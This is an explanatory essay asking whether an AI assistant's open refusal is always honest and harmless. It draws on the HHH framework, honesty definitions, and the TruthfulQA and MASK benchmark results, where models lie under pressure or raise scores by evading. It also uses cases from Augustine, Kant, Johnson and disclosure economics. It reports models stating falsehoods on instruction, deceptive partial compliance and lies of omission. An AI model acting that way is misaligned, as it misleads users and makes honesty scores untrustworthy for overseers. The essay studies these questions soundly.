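# Whether refusing to answer is always both honest and harmless

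## The argument that an assistant can always refuse

Developers want AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude to be honest and to do no harm. These aims seem bound to conflict, because some true answers hurt people. According to the refusal argument, they never have to conflict, because an assistant can always decline to answer, which is neither dishonest nor harmful. The only downside, on this argument, is that the asker gets no help. "Refusal" here means telling the asker that the assistant is declining all or part of the request.

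If refusing is always both honest and harmless, developers can treat honesty and harmlessness as absolute rules and argue only about how much usefulness to give up for them. Otherwise, some requests leave an assistant with no reply that follows both rules, and somebody has to decide which rule it should break.

### Helpful, honest and harmless

The usual aims for an AI assistant come from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, in which Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic proposed calling an AI "aligned" if it was helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful assistant clearly attempts to do the task or answer the question, unless that would be harmful. An honest one gives accurate information, expresses the right amount of confidence in it and does not misrepresent its own abilities. A harmless one avoids giving offence, takes care with sensitive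 advice and politely refuses to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb, so refusal was part of the framework from the start. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) counts the framework among the most prominent and influential for assistants.

Askell and colleagues expected the three aims to conflict, and in an appendix they sorted the conflicts by who is involved. Some involve only one person's interests. For example, nobody can be honest with a friend for long without hurting the friend's feelings. Others arise between people, as when a user wants help building a bomb to use on others. The researchers thought conflicts within one person's interests might be superficial, since all three aims may reduce to what is good for that person. They took conflicts between people more seriously, because an assistant cannot fully serve two people who want incompatible things.

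In both examples, the assistant has a response that is honest and harmless. It can keep its hurtful opinion to itself, and it can refuse to help with the bomb, which was the intended response. Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, come closer to a case with no such response when they describe a doctor or lawyer who must convey critical but distressing information, and they would rank the three aims differently in different settings. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026), a study of how language models prioritise values, includes honesty against harmlessness and honesty against privacy among sixteen pairs in tension. But two values can be in tension and still both be satisfied, and the refusal argument claims only that honesty and harmlessness can always be satisfied together.

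In the 2021 appendix, Askell and colleagues point out that if it is always harmful to fail to do what is in someone's best interest, then helpfulness and harmlessness are nearly the same. They kept the two apart because they found it easier in practice to distinguish active harm from a withheld benefit. The refusal argument depends on that separation, because without it, every refusal of a request that would have done the asker good is itself a harm.

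### Three standards of honesty

Whether a refusal is honest depends on how much honesty demands. The weakest standard, lie-avoidance, requires only that you never assert what you believe to be false. James Edwin Mahon surveys definitions of lying in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008). On the traditional definition, to lie is to make a statement you believe to be false to another person, intending them to believe it is true. Some philosophers don't require the intention to deceive, and neither does lie-avoidance. Either way, a lie requires a statement, so a "lie of omission" is not a lie, though a minority of writers would count withholding information with intent to deceive.

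Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, carry a standard of this sort over to machines. They call an AI system honest if it asserts only what it believes, or in symbols:

for every statement S, states(S) ⇒ believes(S).

A system that never states anything trivially avoids stating falsehoods, as they note. They therefore want developers to aim for systems that state only what is true and also state what is true when asked. They compare these two goals to soundness and completeness in logic. In those terms, an assistant that refuses stays sound but becomes less complete.

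Evans and colleagues prefer to check an AI's statements against the facts rather than its beliefs, partly because it is not obvious what a language model "believes". The choice makes little difference to the refusal argument, because an assistant that makes no statement on a matter contradicts neither its beliefs nor the facts.

Non-deception is stricter because it forbids intentionally creating or sustaining a false belief by any means. In an example from Mahon's survey, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary replies that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks. That is true, and she also had a date with him the night before. Mary hasn't lied, but she has tried to deceive John. A person can also deceive by keeping silent.

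Definitions of deception differ on whether it includes preventing a person from acquiring a true belief, for instance by hiding a page of the newspaper. If it does, then every well-kept secret is deceptive, and so is any refusal that keeps the asker from the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the natural reply that ignorance is different from error. Someone who has no idea what the capital of Estonia is has not been fooled, unlike someone who has been persuaded that it is Riga. The definition of non-deception used here follows that distinction, so a refusal can be non-deceptive if it leaves the asker uninformed, but not if its purpose is to leave the asker misinformed.

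The strictest standard is candour, which adds a duty to tell people what they need to know, within limits. Evans and colleagues describe a similar standard, broad truthfulness. A broadly truthful system also avoids misleading people with true statements, is clear, informative and mostly cooperative, and is open about the limits of its knowledge. They would like AI systems to behave this way but judged the idea too vague to enforce. The narrower standard they recommend would almost never require a system to reveal any particular thing and would always let it stay silent.

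Other researchers define honesty to include a duty to answer. Huang and colleagues report one such definition, under which an honest model should "candidly answer questions it knows" and admit to the ones it doesn't. Even in the 2021 appendix, the honest assistant always tries to convey accurate information. On a strict reading of either account, an assistant that knows the answer but declines to give it falls short of honesty.

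### The four premises

With those terms in place, the refusal argument has four premises:

1. An assistant can always refuse.
2. Refusing is honest.
3. Refusing is harmless.
4. All that a refusal costs is helpfulness.

Kazeev and Phan (2026) give the clearest recent statement of this argument in *Position*, where they call refusal the "ever-present escape hatch". They treat designing an assistant as a constrained optimisation problem, in which the goal is to make the assistant as competent as possible without breaking the rules of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Declining a request satisfies every rule but sacrifices competence. They do not list harmlessness by name, so the refusal argument discussed here is a close variant of theirs that adds harmlessness to the rules.

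Kazeev and Phan also give the clearest exception to the first premise. Some governments require AI models to endorse particular claims. Where the law merely forbids a subject, a model can decline to discuss it, and Kazeev and Phan want the developer to disclose that restriction as far as the law allows. Where the law compels false speech, the model cannot stay silent, and the developer must obey or leave the market. The premise then holds only if the company's decision to leave counts as a refusal in place of the model's.

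The idea that refusing is harmless but unhelpful was already familiar. According to *Constitutional AI* (2022), an assistant that answered every question with "I don't know" would be harmless and completely useless. The example doesn't quite fit the refusal argument, because an assistant that did know would be feigning ignorance, which even lie-avoidance forbids. The argument needs an assistant that says openly that it won't answer. The researchers' earlier assistant had become evasive because the people rating its replies rewarded evasion, so the paper's aim was to train one that would engage with a bad request and explain its refusal.

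A deliberately vague answer that hides that the assistant is holding something back is not a refusal in the sense used here either, and its honesty needs a separate defence. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users react to refusals, separates flat refusals, refusals with a reason and offers of related help from "partial compliance", a reply that looks cooperative but is vague or incomplete on purpose. Unlike partial compliance, the other three can make it clear to the asker that the assistant is holding something back. If the assistant gives a reason for refusing, that reason must also be true.

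Experiments with reward models, the programs that score an assistant's replies during training, give some support to the idea that the drawback of refusing is lost helpfulness. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compares models trained for helpfulness, for harmlessness and for both. Harmlessness training gave the best overall results except on tasks where a proper answer was better than a refusal, and training for both aims together produced tension inside the model. However, the models trained for harmlessness did better than those trained for helpfulness on tests designed to catch answers that were superficially helpful but misleading or poor. The study provides evidence about how often refusing withholds something useful, but it cannot establish that this is the only drawback of refusing.

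### A question at the clinic

Suppose an addiction clinic uses an AI assistant that books appointments and has access to its patient list. Someone messages the assistant with a man's full name and asks whether he is a patient. The sender is unidentified and might be the man's employer, or a relative he has not told.

If he is a patient, "yes" is true and exposes him. "No" protects him and is a lie. The assistant could say that it doesn't know, but it does, so that is a lie as well. What remains is to decline, with something like "I don't answer questions about who is a patient here." The possibilities look like this:

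| Reply | If he is a patient | If he is not |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | True, but exposes him | A lie that may harm him |
| "No" | A lie | True, and seems to harm nobody |
| "I don't know" | A lie | A lie |
| An open refusal | No lie, and seems to expose nothing | No lie, and seems to expose nothing |

Only the refusal seems acceptable in terms of both honesty and harm. The asker doesn't get an answer, but hardly anyone would say the asker was entitled to one in this case.

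American law already requires something similar of human staff. The eCFR's *§ 2.13 Confidentiality restrictions and safeguards* is part of the federal rules on the records of people treated for addiction. Under it, a facility publicly known to offer only such treatment needs the patient's written consent or a court order to acknowledge that a named person is a patient, even if the asker is a police officer or seems to know already. Any other answer must avoid affirmatively revealing that the person has had treatment. Staff may hand over a copy of the regulations and explain that they restrict the disclosure of patient records, but may not say that they restrict the disclosure of this particular person's records. The lawmakers evidently thought that the wording of a refusal could matter.

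### The formal version

The clinic table generalises. For any request q, let R(q) be the set of replies the assistant could give. Let H(q) be the replies in it that are honest, by whichever standard one has chosen, and let S(q) be the replies that are harmless. Write ⊥ for an open refusal. The first three premises then amount to this:

- ⊥ is in R(q), for every q;
- ⊥ is in H(q), for every q;
- ⊥ is in S(q), for every q.

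It follows that ⊥ is in both H(q) and S(q), so H(q) ∩ S(q) is never empty. A proof that honesty and harmlessness are incompatible would need at least one request for which this overlap is empty, so no such proof is possible if the premises hold.

That proof doesn't use the fourth premise, which concerns how much helpfulness is lost by following the two rules. If the assistant chooses the most helpful reply in H(q) ∩ S(q), the loss is the gap in helpfulness between that reply and the most helpful one in all of R(q). By the fourth premise, this gap is the only loss. For many requests it is zero, because the most helpful reply is already honest and harmless. Kazeev and Phan describe refusal as the fallback for when the set of permitted replies is empty. By their own account that set can't be empty, because it contains the refusal. Presumably they mean that no permitted reply does what the user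 asked.

Other fields commonly add an option to decline. *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (2018), a study of fairness in automated decisions, lets a classifier (a program that sorts cases into yes and no) output ⊥ instead of deciding. It calculates conditional error rates from only the cases the classifier decided, and warns that such rates can be difficult to interpret. An assistant's perfect record on the questions it chose to answer would need the same caution.

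Some engineers build assistants this way. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes a training method that makes harmlessness "non-negotiable" and improves helpfulness only within that constraint. But the method enforces safety on average, not for each reply. The refusal argument covers every request, so it describes what an assistant could do without guaranteeing what a trained one will do.

The proof follows mostly from its definitions, and a different definition of honesty can reverse the result. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) contains an impossibility theorem about honesty alone. A model receives the same question in two possible worlds. In one, the question has an answer, and honesty requires the model to give it with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is a small allowance for error. In the other, there is no answer, and honesty requires the model to abstain with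 at least the same probability. The model can't tell the worlds apart, so its probabilities are the same in both. The two required probabilities add up to at least 2 − 2ε, which is more than 1 whenever ε is below one half, but the probabilities of different replies cannot sum to more than 1. The theorem depends on treating an abstention as dishonest where an answer exists. If abstaining counts as honest in both worlds, a model that always abstains is always honest, and the theorem no longer holds.

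The proof also treats each request separately. Whether a reply belongs in H(q) or S(q) does not depend on how the assistant answers the same question about somebody else. If the honesty or harmlessness of a refusal depends on when else the assistant refuses, ⊥ may belong in those sets under one pattern of refusing and not under another.

Apart from the objection that some laws compel speech, the serious objections are to the other three premises, not the first. If a refusal misleads the asker, refusing is not always honest by the standard of non-deception, though the refusal may not be a lie. If a refusal reveals what it was meant to protect, refusing is not always harmless. The complaint that a refusal omits something the asker needed to know is an objection about honesty only for those who accept candour as the standard. Anyone with a weaker standard will count the omission as lost helpfulness,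 as the fourth premise does. If a refusal leaves a person seriously worse off, both the harmlessness of refusing and the claim that only helpfulness suffers are in doubt, and the argument then depends mostly on the old distinction between actively harming someone and withholding a benefit.

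## Honesty tests that count a refusal as honest

Two well-known tests of AI honesty count refusing as honest, which is the second premise of the refusal argument. A model that declined every question would get a perfect score on either test. That score would not be evidence for the premise, because the premise is built into the scoring rules.

### TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) measures how often language models repeat common misconceptions, using 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of them. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 replied that you will have seven years of bad luck. *TruthfulQA* counts an answer as truthful if and only if it avoids asserting a false statement, so a refusal is truthful, and so is a true but irrelevant remark.

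They also marked "I don't know" as true, even if the model in some sense knew the answer, because nobody had a systematic way to tell what a language model "knows". In this respect the test is laxer than a standard of not lying, since a model that pretends not to know is still scored as truthful.

Lin and colleagues noted that a model answering "No comment" to every question would be perfectly truthful by their definition, so they also graded whether each answer was informative, meaning that it reduced the uncertainty raised by the question. This matches the refusal argument's fourth premise, because a refusal loses marks for informativeness but not for truthfulness.

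The best result looked much worse when answers had to be informative as well as true. GPT-3, given a prompt instructing it to be truthful, gave true answers to 58% of the questions, but only 21% of its answers were both true and informative. A human participant scored 94% and 87% on the same two measures. With the default prompt, 20% of GPT-3's answers were true and 18% were both true and informative. The instruction to be truthful nearly tripled the share of true answers, but more than nine-tenths of the gain came from uninformative ones, such as "I have no comment" in reply to a question about great investments with no risk at all. The smallest version of another model, UnifiedQA, also gave true answers to 58% of the questions, but only 8% of its answers were both true and informative.

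### How MASK tests for lies

TruthfulQA doesn't distinguish lies from mistakes, and a model that repeats a superstition may only be mistaken. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) set out to measure lying separately. The team, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, collected 1,500 situations that give a model some incentive to lie. They adopted the traditional definition of lying from Mahon's survey, which requires an intention to be believed. They did not check each reply for that intention, but chose situations, such as drafting a press statement, in which a falsehood could plausibly deceive somebody.

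Each test has four steps:

1. **Proposition.** The researchers pick a checkable proposition and leave one part of it open, for example whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%.
2. **Pressure prompt.** They give the model a reason to fill in the wrong value. Some prompts ask it to continue a draft that contains a falsehood. Others supply the facts privately and encourage the model to tell the user something else.
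3. **Belief questions.** Separately and without pressure, they ask the model about the proposition three times. If the proposition is a yes-or-no matter, they add two related questions. If the answers are inconsistent, they record that the model has no belief. They skip this step when the prompt itself supplied the facts.
4. **Comparison.** A second language model reads the replies and works out which value each one asserts, and a program compares the statement made under pressure with the belief. Phrases like "some people say" count as asserting nothing.

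The model lied if its statement contradicts its belief, and was honest if they match. Everything else goes into a third category, which holds open refusals, evasive replies and cases where the model had no stable belief. The researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels agreed with the automated results 86.4% of the time.

The honesty score is 1 − P(lie), where P(lie) is the share of all cases in which the model lied, so a reply in the third category earns as much credit as an honest one. Ren and colleagues deliberately measured explicit falsehoods and left out deception by withholding true information, so MASK tests for lie-avoidance but not for non-deception.

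### What the scores contain

The full MASK results show what makes up each score. All figures are percentages, and the last column excludes the third category.

| Model | Honest | Lied | Neither | Honesty score | Honest ÷ (honest + lied) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6 | 26.6 | 25.8 | 73.4 | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6 | 28.0 | 50.4 | 72.0 | 44 |
| GPT-4o | 21.8 | 44.5 | 33.7 | 55.5 | 33 |
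| Grok 2 | 14.2 | 63.0 | 22.8 | 37.0 | 18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9 | 13.1 | 73.0 | 86.9 | 51 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of cases, so it scored 73.4. It was explicitly honest in 47.6% of cases, according to the paper's full results, and the other 26 points or so came from refusing, evading or having no stable belief. (The paper's main text gives the highest rate of explicit honesty as 46%, which would make the remainder at least 27 points.) Llama 3.1 405B scored almost as well, although it was honest less than half as often.

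Llama 3.2 1B, a tiny model, has the best score in the full results even though it was honest in only 13.9% of cases. Its score is probably due more to ignorance than to refusals. Small models fail the consistency checks more often, and a model can't contradict a belief it doesn't have. Ren and colleagues recalculated the scores without the no-belief cases to see whether this explained why larger models did worse. The relationship between size and score weakened, but larger models still tended to score lower.

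Scale Labs warns on *MASK*, the test's public leaderboard, that models score higher when their beliefs are unclear. It puts the share of evasive or no-belief replies at about 25–35% across models. Claude Sonnet 4, in its "thinking" mode, scored 95.3. If its share of such replies was in that range, it was explicitly honest in only 60–70% of cases.

### Whether a refusal should earn credit

The main argument for this scoring is that it measures lying separately from evasion. A reader of *The MASK Benchmark*, the team's post on the forum LessWrong, preferred the formula in the table's last column. One of the researchers replied that a model that always evades should count as lying 0% of the time. The team had also considered dropping the no-belief cases from the main score, but doubted that it was fair to compare models on different sets of examples. The reader's formula has the same drawback,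 and it gives no score to a model that always refuses, because it would divide zero by zero.

Refusing is also often the best reply to a MASK prompt. Some prompts are requests to write disinformation, which most developers would want the model to decline. A test that marked this refusal as dishonest would penalise the model for being harmless.

The argument against this scoring is that it rewards refusing to answer. A developer can raise a model's score by training it either to tell the truth under pressure or to avoid the question, and the score alone does not show which. TruthfulQA has the same weakness but reports informativeness alongside truthfulness, whereas the MASK leaderboard ranks models by one number.

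This matters more when a company uses the score to decide whether to release a model. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* reported that in 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI adopted a rule that a model's dishonesty rate on MASK must be below 50% before deployment. A model that refused everything would have passed. According to a coda in the post's LessWrong version, xAI soon released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a rate of 71.9%. xAI explained that it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant.

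The third category also contains replies that are hard to describe as silence. In the LessWrong exchange, the researcher conceded that MASK marks lies of omission as evasion, although they still manipulate what the user believes. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) studies an automated detector of AI misbehaviour. On the MASK prompts that ask a model to continue a draft, the detector flagged as lies 13 replies that the reference grader had not. In 11 of them, the model had continued a draft stating the false claim rather than openly refusing, and the grader had recorded "no commitment". One of these false claims was that George Washington Carver is best known for inventing peanut butter.

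### Results from 2026

Newer models do much better on MASK. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of an Anthropic system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a model), lists an honesty rate of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview and 90.3% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that the model is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often obeys instructions to say something it knows is false if it judges that the falsehood would do little harm.

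For factual questions asked without pressure, Anthropic discusses abstentions separately from correct and incorrect answers. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. This kind of net score evidently does not count an abstention as equal to a correct answer.

xAI keeps to the original rule. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), a reply counts as a lie only if the model has consistent beliefs and explicitly contradicts them. Grok 4.20 lied in 27% of cases on a modified version of MASK, down from 43% for Grok 4. The company later switched to "MASK-Rectified", which no longer counts obvious role-play as lying. Dishonesty on this version was 0.67% in xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, where the company treats the figure as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail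 result". It rose to 1.90% in xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*. Neither card gives a separate figure for refusals or evasions, so nobody can tell from them how much of the remaining 98% or 99% was honest speech.

Researchers who use MASK do not agree on what "honesty" means in its results. Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, report a starting score of 20.8 for Llama 3.1 8B. They appear to have counted only explicit honesty, because in the original results that model was explicitly honest in 18.8% of cases and had an honesty score of 76.5. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) gives Llama 3.3 70B a starting score of 53.6 and calls this the "fraction of honest answers". This score probably includes evasions, because it is close to that model's original honesty score of 55.1 and far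 from its 24.7% rate of explicit honesty.

Both studies tried to make models more honest by adjusting their internal activity as they wrote. Góral and colleagues raised their score from 20.8 to 38.0, which probably means the model told the truth more often. The 2026 study raised its score from 53.6 to as much as 81.2. If evasions count towards that score, the improvement could have come from more truth-telling, more refusals or both.

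*Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a developer's safety report on a coding model, defines the honesty score as the proportion of honest responses. A model that always refused would score 0 by this definition and 100 by the original formula. The report gives scores of about 45% for the developer's own model and 88.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Like MASK, it puts deflecting and refusing in the same category.

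### Tests that separate refusal from evasion

Some other tests look for deception that involves no false statement. One is Liars' Bench, which, according to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), includes scenarios of strategic omission and evasion through irrelevant truths. TruthfulQA would count an irrelevant truth as truthful.

*Confidently Deceptive* (2026), a study of how deception relates to a model's confidence, has the clearest grading rules on refusals. Under these rules, a model that openly declines to disclose something, or that protects private information, has not deceived anyone. Withholding information is deceptive only if the evidence supports an attempt to create or preserve a materially false impression. If a model declines but then gives deceptive content anyway, that content still counts as deception. These rules are close to the standard of non-deception, and the clinic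 assistant's open refusal would pass them.

DeceptionBench, another test, counts an evasive non-answer as deceptive if it serves a deceptive goal. A grader who applies such a rule needs evidence of what the model was trying to do, and the reply alone may not supply it. The detector in *Just Ask Jev* could not identify these replies as deceptive unless it was also given the goal. With the goal included, its overall score on the test rose from 0.926 to 0.976, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

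## The fugitive and the anonymous author: when silence answers the question

A grader who marks an open refusal as honest looks only at what the reply asserts. But people also draw conclusions from a refusal, and sometimes they can work out what the speaker was trying to withhold. Philosophers discussed this problem long before AI assistants existed. They were mostly asking whether a person may ever lie, but they also described when refusing protects a secret and when it doesn't.

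### The bishop who would not say

The best case for refusing is Augustine's account, in *On Lying*, of Firmus, a former bishop of Thagaste in Roman North Africa, who was hiding a man the emperor wanted. When the emperor sent officers for the man, Firmus told them he could neither lie nor betray anyone. They tortured him, but he kept to his answer. They then brought him before the emperor, who admired his conduct so much that he readily pardoned the fugitive.

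Firmus's refusal was honest by ordinary standards. *On Lying*, from about AD 395, describes a liar as someone who has one thing in mind and expresses another, in words or by signs. Firmus said what he had in mind. He didn't pretend not to know or send the officers to the wrong place, so he also met the stricter standard of non-deception, and the fugitive came to no harm.

The refusal worked partly because the officers were looking for a place, and refusing to answer didn't reveal one. Firmus did give away that he knew where the man was, because somebody who didn't know could have said so. He also had to bear the pain, and he was lucky in his emperor, since a different one could have killed him and searched his house.

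Firmus suffered for his refusal. If refusing to answer sacrifices only helpfulness, as the fourth premise claims, then only the person who wanted an answer should lose anything. The officers did go without one, but Firmus lost far more. Augustine knew this was a lot to ask. He imagined a more timid person calling it foolish to suffer so much, and praised Firmus anyway.

He then turned to a harder case, in which the officers ask whether the man is in one particular house, and he is. Anyone who keeps quiet or refuses to tell gives the man away, because the officers can reason that a person who would neither lie nor betray would have said "no" if the man were somewhere else. Augustine advises saying that you know where the man is but will never reveal it, whether or not he is in the house they named. The officers may then lose interest in that house and start demanding the real location.

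The table shows why the advice helps. It assumes that you know where the man is and that you won't lie.

| What they ask and how you respond | If he is in your house | If he is somewhere else |
|---|---|---|
| "Where is he?" You always refuse | Refusal | Refusal |
| "Is he in your house?" You refuse only if he is | Refusal | "No" |
| "Is he in your house?" You follow Augustine's advice | "I know, but I won't say" | "I know, but I won't say" |

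In the middle row, the reply depends on where the man is, so the officers can infer his location from it. In the other two rows, they hear the same words wherever he is. Augustine's advice is a form of uniform refusal, which means refusing a type of question in the same way whatever the true answer is. The drawback is that you must refuse even when a truthful "no" would have hurt nobody, and you may be tortured for it.

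### The murderer's question

A much more famous fugitive appears in Immanuel Kant's 1797 essay *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives*. The French writer Benjamin Constant had complained that an unnamed German philosopher thought it a crime to lie to a murderer who asks whether our friend, whom he is chasing, is hiding in our house. Kant replied by defending that view.

According to Timmermann (2025), in *Bidding farewell to Kant's 'murderer at the door'*, the example has roots in the Hebrew Bible and in Xenophon, and Augustine formalised it. By Kant's time, he writes, it had long been a stock exercise in academic debates, much as trolley problems are now. In a children's book of 1792, a captain storms into a house with his sword drawn and demands to know whether his servant is there, while the servant hides in a locked wardrobe nearby.

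Most people who first meet the case wonder why the householder doesn't just refuse to answer. Kant rules this out at the start. He asks what a man may do when he "cannot avoid answering Yes or No", and he keeps returning to this restriction. The duty he defends concerns statements that a person cannot avoid, and it binds the householder "if he must speak at all". Timmermann explains that the murderer forces a yes or a no by threatening to kill the householder too. Without that threat, in Timmermann's view, silence would be both innocuous and effective.

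This supports the refusal argument. Moral philosophy's best-known conflict between honesty and preventing harm arises only after someone has made refusal impossible. A householder who could safely refuse to answer would not have to choose between lying and betraying the fugitive.

The restriction is less absolute than it looks, though. Firmus refused even under torture, so "cannot avoid" must mean that refusing would be too great a sacrifice for the householder, not that it is impossible. Timmermann's remark that silence would be effective is also doubtful. The murderer is asking about this particular house, so his question is the harder of Augustine's two. If he knows that the householder would gladly say "no" if the friend were elsewhere, he learns from the silence that the friend is there. He is also armed and can enter the house without an answer.

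Kant had seen this difficulty in his earlier *Lectures on Ethics*. Suppose a robber who is sure I am carrying cash asks, "Have you any money on you?" If I say yes, he takes it. If I say no, I lie. If I say nothing, he concludes that I have some. Silence is useless here even without a threat, because it gives him the same information as "yes". Kant then lists the use of force and the failure of silence as separate conditions of the speaker's predicament, whereas in the 1797 essay he relies on compulsion.

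The same lectures contain a more everyday version. Kant warns that silence is "a treacherous ally" in company. If someone asks a man for his opinion and he says nothing, the others assume that it must be the worst possible opinion, or he would not mind giving it. Kant thought clever talkers kept secrets better than quiet people because they could improvise a non-committal reply. But such a reply isn't an open refusal, so it can't support the refusal argument.

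Compulsion and inference can therefore both defeat a refusal, and inference matters more for an AI assistant. Nobody can torture an assistant, and laws that compel it to speak are a special case, but any user can think about why it declined.

### "Equivalent to a confession"

Between 1769 and 1772, the London newspaper *Public Advertiser* printed a series of ferocious political letters signed "Junius". Junius attacked ministers and even the king, and the government tried and failed to find out who he was. In *The Life of Samuel Johnson, LL.D*, Boswell recalls asking Johnson over breakfast in Oxford on June 13, 1784, whether the man who wrote the letters could deny it if someone asked him.

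Johnson was unsure whether the author could rightly deny writing the work, but he was sure that refusing to answer would expose him. If the author stays silent, hesitates or evades the question, "it will be held equivalent to a confession", so Johnson thought a flat denial was the only effective way to keep such a secret. He then imagined that the author had confided in him and that he was the one being asked. Silence would give the secret away in this case too. This second case is closer to that of an AI assistant, which usually holds other people's secrets, as the clinic's assistant does.

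The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick made a narrower claim in *Methods of Ethics*. In a survey of what ordinary people believe about truthfulness, he singled out questions that the asker has no right to put and where "a mere refusal to answer would practically reveal an important secret". He thereby implied that a refusal is good enough for other intrusive questions. Johnson seems to have thought that a refusal always gives the secret away, at least when the question is about who wrote something.

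Johnson's claim is easier to test with numbers. By 1885, a dictionary of pseudonyms listed 51 people whom somebody had credited with the letters, including the historian Edward Gibbon and King George III. Suppose that one of the 51 wrote them, that each was equally likely to have done so, and that when a journalist asked them all, the real author refused to answer.

- If the other 50 all deny it, the journalist has found Junius, and Johnson is right.
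- If 20 of the other 50 also refuse, perhaps because they never discuss anonymous writing, the author is one of 21 silent people. The chance that any one of them is Junius has risen from about 2% to about 5%.
- If all 50 refuse, the journalist has learned nothing.

How much a refusal reveals therefore depends on how often innocent people also refuse. A refusal is *informative* if it is more likely when the secret is true than when it is false. The author's refusal is informative in the first two cases, but it amounts to a confession only in the first.

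Real suspects did deny writing the letters. The Irish politician Henry Grattan wrote in an 1805 letter that he knew nothing about Junius except that he himself was not the author. Edmund Burke told Johnson that he hadn't written them either. Johnson thought Burke quite capable of writing them, but believed him because he did not think Burke would deliberately lie. An innocent man who can clear himself so easily has little reason to stay silent, so people are bound to wonder about a suspect who does.

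Burke's case also shows that a reputation for honesty makes silence more revealing. A trusted person could end a rumour by denying it, so people notice when he doesn't. They infer less from the silence of someone nobody trusts, because a denial would gain him little. It doesn't help an honest author that a less scrupulous one would lie, because liars join the innocent in denying authorship, and the only authors who stay silent are honest ones.

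A refusal can reveal the answer, which is awkward for anyone who wants an assistant to treat honesty as an absolute rule. The more reliably the assistant follows the rule, the more people will believe it when it says "no", and the more they can learn when it refuses to answer instead.

### How silence unravels

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an argument about what people should conclude when someone with private information keeps quiet. Grossman wrote about warranties and product quality, and Milgrom about good and bad news more generally. Economists call the result "unravelling" because silence hides less at each step, until it hides nothing.

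Suppose five people are each selling a used car. The cars look alike, but they are worth £1,000, £2,000, £3,000, £4,000 and £5,000. Each seller has a mechanic's report that proves what the car is worth. Showing it costs nothing, and nobody can forge one. Buyers know all of this except which car is which. If a seller doesn't show a report, buyers pay the average value of the cars that seller might have.

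If nobody shows a report, that average is £3,000. The owners of the two best cars can get more by showing theirs, so they do. Buyers then know that any silent seller has one of the three worst cars, so they lower their price to £2,000. Now the owner of the £3,000 car does better by showing the report, and so on.

| Stage | Cars whose sellers are silent | Price for a silent seller's car | Who gains by showing a report |
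|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All five | £3,000 | Owners of the £4,000 and £5,000 cars |
| 2 | £1,000, £2,000, £3,000 | £2,000 | Owner of the £3,000 car |
| 3 | £1,000, £2,000 | £1,500 | Owner of the £2,000 car |
| 4 | £1,000 | £1,000 | Nobody |

By the last stage, saying nothing reveals as much as showing a report with the figure £1,000. The owner of the worst car told no lies and disclosed nothing, but still could not keep the secret. The buyers took silence to mean the worst, as Kant's dinner companions did. In practice, sellers and buyers who understand the situation can skip the intermediate stages.

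The conclusion depends on the assumptions. If showing a report costs £600, the owner of the £2,000 car would keep £1,400 by showing one. That owner would get £1,500 by staying silent along with the owner of the worst car, so both stay silent and buyers can't tell their cars apart.

Silence also becomes safer if some people are silent for innocent reasons. Suppose there are five more sellers, whose cars have the same range of values but who have no reports to show. Buyers can't distinguish them from sellers who are hiding something. The owners of the £1,000 and £2,000 cars who do have reports can then stay silent too, and the price for a silent seller's car settles at about £2,570. The 20 people who refused to answer on principle made Junius's silence safer in the same way.

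In the Junius example, silence identifies the author in a single step, because there are only two kinds of suspect and every innocent one can easily deny authorship and be believed. Similarly, when an assistant known to be honest gives an answer, its reputation makes the answer believable, as the mechanic's report does for the claim it supports.

An assistant has nothing to sell, but training it to be helpful can push it in the same direction. In the formal version of the refusal argument, the assistant gives the most helpful reply that is both honest and harmless. If someone asks whether the man is a patient at the addiction clinic, that reply is "no" when he is not and a refusal when he is. Anyone who understands the rule can then read a refusal as "yes". A refusal that looked harmless on its own becomes harmful when the assistant chooses the best permitted reply to each question separately.

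### What people infer in experiments

Johnson predicted what people would think, and Grossman and Milgrom worked out what perfectly rational people would think, but neither settles what actual people do. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the unravelling argument with a simple game between a sender and a receiver. The sender had private information and could disclose or withhold it. The receiver then had to act on the disclosure or the silence. The researchers also asked the players about their beliefs, to compare them with what the players did.

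The senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, as the argument predicts for the early stages. But many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence for the process to finish. In the car example, this is like buyers still paying £2,000 to silent sellers when only the two worst cars were left, and so overpaying by £500 on average. The senders seem to have expected this, since how much they withheld was strongly related to what they thought receivers would do, and their expectations were accurate on average.

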